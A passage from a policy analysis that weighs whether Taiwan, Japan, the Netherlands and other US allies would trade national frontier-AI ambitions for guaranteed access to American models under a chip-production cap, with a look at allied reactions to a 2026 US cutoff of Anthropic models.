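A promise of access over the internet would also be weak because Taiwan connects to the rest of the world through undersea cables, which China could cut in a blockade. Taiwan might then lose access to American servers even if Washington kept its promise. The government already plans for such emergencies. MODA requires the computing centres it supports to have off-site backups and continuity plans, and it links this requirement to self-reliance. President William Lai opened a state computing centre in Tainan in December 2025 (NCHC, *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects*,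 2025).

To be useful to Taiwan, a guarantee would have to put chips and a current copy of the model weights on the island. Washington might well refuse, because no other partner is as exposed to an invasion in which China could seize the copy.

### Japan

Japan deliberately mixes American and domestic AI, a strategy that Chatham House calls hedging. It relies on American companies for chips, cloud services and frontier models, and invests in Japanese-language models for government services. It does this partly because its working population is declining sharply. A dependable supply of American models would help Japan cope with that decline, if the supply were large enough.

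A newer project, Noetra, is developing models for robots, factories and transport rather than a chatbot. It has 44 investors, and its research effort includes Sony, SoftBank and Honda. Brookings reports that its roadmap includes a model that handles many kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government was considering about ¥1 trillion over five years for a domestic developer.

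Access to an American model would not replace the Noetra project, because much of its value lies in the operating data of Japanese factories. Brookings suggests training methods that let companies improve a shared model without raw data leaving their plants. Honda would presumably find that easier to accept than sending the data to California.

But Noetra depends on Washington too. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Brookings notes exposes it to American jurisdiction. Tokyo would struggle to defend Noetra as a guard against American pressure when the US government could withhold Noetra's chips. This probably makes Japan more willing to negotiate. Under an output cap, Tokyo would need both chips for Noetra and access to frontier models, and it could ask for them together. Even if each Rubin chip is counted as ten H100s, the cluster would be little more than a quarter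 of frontier scale, so a cap could accommodate it.

### The Netherlands

Of the four countries, the Netherlands spends the least on national AI models and has perhaps the strongest position in chip-making. In 2023 the government provided €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model that public research bodies are training on lawfully obtained data. A planned AI centre and supercomputer in Groningen, costing about €200 million, has national, regional and EU funding. These sums are too small to build a frontier model, so the Netherlands would give up very little by promising not to build one.

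Dutch politicians worry more about American control over services the country already uses. In March 2025 parliament passed motions urging the government to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies. US sanctions on a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court in The Hague also reportedly disrupted the court's access to technology (The Strategist, *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, 2026). A guarantee under which American companies ran more of the government's systems would increase this worry.

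For the Dutch, the cap itself would be the bigger sacrifice, because it would limit sales of ASML's machines and access to American models would do little for the company's workers and suppliers. The government might reasonably ask for compensation, or for a protected role in maintaining and replacing machines under the cap. It would also struggle to negotiate alone. Chatham House describes ASML as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands, but Dutch companies work in a single European market, and Germany and France would expect the Dutch government to use ASML to bargain for them too.

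### What access could and could not give them

The table sorts the main aims of these programmes. The last column is a judgement, and it assumes that Washington keeps its word.

| Aim | Where it appears | Could a US guarantee meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Japan's shrinking workforce, South Korea's slow growth | Yes, if the quantity is large enough |
| Cyber defence | South Korea's "K-Mythos" | Largely, if security agencies get new models without delay |
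| Language and culture | Taiwan's training corpus, GPT-NL | Partly, with a right to adapt the model |
| Domestic industry | Noetra, Taiwan's photonics research | No |
| Secrecy | Japanese factory data, Dutch government systems | Only with a local copy on isolated machines |
| Freedom from US conditions | South Korea's "full-stack" ambition | No |

Keeping data at home does not guarantee secrecy, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. Chatham House finds growing concern about the law even among US allies. In November 2025 a Canadian government paper warned that Canada's control of its own data would be at risk if another jurisdiction claimed and exercised legal power over that data.

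Guaranteed access might harm domestic AI companies. Governments want these companies for the wages, taxes and exports they bring, much as they want car makers. If Washington promised every Korean business the best American models at a fair price, Korean developers would lose some of the customers their government is trying to win for them.

Still, none of the projects described here would reach frontier scale. If the bargain restricted only the largest training runs, allies could keep nearly everything they are now paying for and would give up only the right to try to train frontier models later. The Dutch might not mind losing that right, but South Korea has just put $3.5 billion into keeping that option open.

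### How allies reacted to the cutoff

Britain first responded in June by asking for its access back. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the prime minister's office spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, however, cites reports that US officials had meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely and had not been aiming at Britain or Europe.

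British ministers soon called for domestic capability as well. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that the order showed Britain needed more of its own AI, and pointed out that drones and cyber defences now use the most capable models. The government had already set up a £500 million fund for British developers. The fund could help some useful companies, but it is about a thousandth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost.

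A House of Commons committee warned on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technologies, a line quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). It asked the government to decide where the country must own a capability, where it can collaborate and where access through a partner is enough, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. This could give an American negotiator room to offer guaranteed access, because the committee accepted that access is sometimes enough and its doubts were about whether it would last.

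The *Financial Times* reported in August that the Cabinet Office had told the business department to urgently assess the economic and security consequences of losing frontier AI, and expected the work to take weeks, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). This was only a request for an assessment. A useful assessment would have to distinguish between losing the newest model for a few weeks, as happened in June, and losing all American AI for a year, because the consequences could differ enormously.

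British confidence fell again in September, when the country's AI Security Institute lost early access to new models. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described the earlier arrangement as patronage that depended on the good grace of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. After the White House backed down in October, Britain was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, Butcher reports. That suggests some sympathy for international limits on AI, though not necessarily for a limit on chips.

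The EU also pursued access and independence together. Its institutions openly demanded access to Mythos while European countries were building their own defence AI, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The drive for independence began before the cutoff. In early June the EU presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, defining sovereignty as the ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies, as Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a cloud and AI law that would add criteria other than price to public purchasing, though Brookings doubts it would change many decisions. More dependable access to American AI would calm some European fears, but it would not end a policy that started for other reasons.

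*Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) asked the Australian government on 13 June to seek an exemption for allies. The letter's introduction mentions experts, researchers and citizens, but the online copy showed only one signatory, a psychiatry registrar named Alistair Quinn, so it is poor evidence of Australian opinion. Its requests are still sensible, and include an exemption for AUKUS and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, a short timetable for restoring access, and consultation before any future restriction. The letter also notes that Australia had signed a memorandum with Anthropic in March that included joint safety evaluations. The US government issued the order without consulting Australia, and it made those evaluations impossible for the two newest models.

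Evidence about the wider public is more indirect. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that a median of 37% of adults across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU. The survey predates the cutoff, and people who distrust American regulation can still use American chatbots. Still, it suggests that a government that gave up national AI for an American promise of access would have to justify the decision to its public.

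### Access, choice or control?

*AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026) makes the best case for putting access first. Ito, who chairs the Japanese developer Sakana AI, argues that models lose their lead within months, so even countries that spend tens of billions on their own models are unlikely to succeed. He thinks they would do better to secure access to the best models, wherever those appear, and get good at switching between them. If customers can switch easily, a government gains little by cutting off any one model. Ito has an interest in this view, since Sakana AI has developed ways of combining other companies' models.

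Switching suppliers protects a customer well against a company that raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but less well against US government restrictions, as the overlapping limits on Anthropic and OpenAI showed in June. Ito also wants each government to employ experts who can test models independently. An ally would need these experts anyway to check that a supplier was keeping to an access agreement.

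Brookings emphasizes preserving choice. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share expensive work, such as large training runs, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. It recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where customers care about who operates a system and under which country's laws. Governments could create this market through their own purchasing. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and binding orders from them would give suppliers income to borrow against. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, capital and launch customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

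This position is fairly easy to combine with an American guarantee. A government could use American frontier models for general work and still insist on a Japanese or European system in its power grid. Brookings says that middle powers should keep using American suppliers. The position would be harder to combine with a strict cap, because the shared training runs and the industrial systems both need chips.

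An article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that if access to a critical national capability is open to negotiation with a foreign government, the capability was never sovereign and the country has only "managed dependency". It also argues that access is lost suddenly when a government intervenes, so contingency plans that assume a slow decline will fail. The article doubts that Australia's minerals could compel Washington to keep supplying AI. It recommends that Australia identify the technologies it must control and build those at home.

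That is persuasive for a small number of systems, such as those that run air defences. It is less helpful for frontier models, which Australia cannot build at any price it is likely to pay. Another Strategist article, *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, accepts the dependence and proposes making it mutual. Like Merchant, it would have Australia host the training of American models, but it also wants the country to work with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada in case Washington turns inward. New Statesman (2026) reports that the Europe 2031 project reached a similar conclusion, arguing that Europe would need to own some indispensable part of the supply chain to be sure of access to the best models.

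Chatham House argues for sovereign AI strategies but considers complete autonomy unattainable. It sets out several routes for middle powers, and the one it calls alignment closely resembles the bargain a chip cap would require. A country commits to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. It gets the best technology quickly without paying to develop it. But it has few options if the superpower's priorities change, it may have to adopt the superpower's rules, and it loses access to technology from the rival bloc.

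Chatham House thinks alignment suits countries that face an acute threat. By that standard, Taiwan should be the most willing of the four to accept, since it already relies on American support for its security. Chatham House prefers hedging for Japan, which has the engineers to manage several suppliers. Governments seem most likely to accept the American guarantee but refuse to make it exclusive, because Seoul and Tokyo have already moved partway toward that position. This is close to what Brookings recommends.

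### What would make the offer easier to accept?

Allies would be most likely to agree if Washington asked them to give up only what they could hardly achieve anyway. The agreement could restrict frontier-scale training and exempt existing national projects by name. The Korean frontier project and Noetra plan to use 37,500 chips between them. If each chip counts as ten H100s, that is about 3% of one year's output under the illustrative cap. Exempting them would be a small concession in return for the consent of two of the countries that the cap depends on.

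The additional terms would have to differ by ally. These are inferences from what each government is now paying for or complaining about.

| Ally | What it would give up | What it would probably want as well |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A later attempt at the frontier | Early access for its security agencies, and chips for its national models |
| Taiwan | Growth in chip production | Weights and chips on the island, and a right to adapt models |
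| Japan | Little, if Noetra can continue | A fixed supply of chips, and protection for factory data |
| Netherlands | Growth in sales of chip-making machines | Compensation for ASML, legal protection for data, and the same access for the rest of the EU |

All four would need terms they could defend to their own parliaments. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to put the access guarantees, data rules and conditions for suspension into a formal agreement, and to keep enough engineers to monitor foreign systems and stop using them if necessary. Washington could also easily provide the consultation requested in the Australian letter. In June allied ministers learned of the order at about the same time as everyone else, which made it look as though Washington had not considered them.

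Allied governments would find an early offer easier to accept than a late one. South Korea expects to choose the finalists in its national model competition in February 2027 and to start the frontier project in March. Once companies have matched the state's money and hired engineers, they will lobby against any agreement that shrinks the project. In Taiwan and the Netherlands, the companies with the most to lose from a cap are already among the most powerful in their countries.

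How these governments would respond is uncertain, because Washington has not offered them this exchange. Their budgets and speeches date from a time of rapidly growing chip production, when a country could buy American AI and also pay for its own, so they show what governments want when they can have both. A proposed cap might make guaranteed access more attractive, since chips would be hard to get, but it might also start a rush to build before the limit took effect. Statements about sovereign AI by officials in Seoul, Taipei, Tokyo and The Hague do not settle which would happen. A written offer stating how many chips and how much inference each country would receive would be a much better test.
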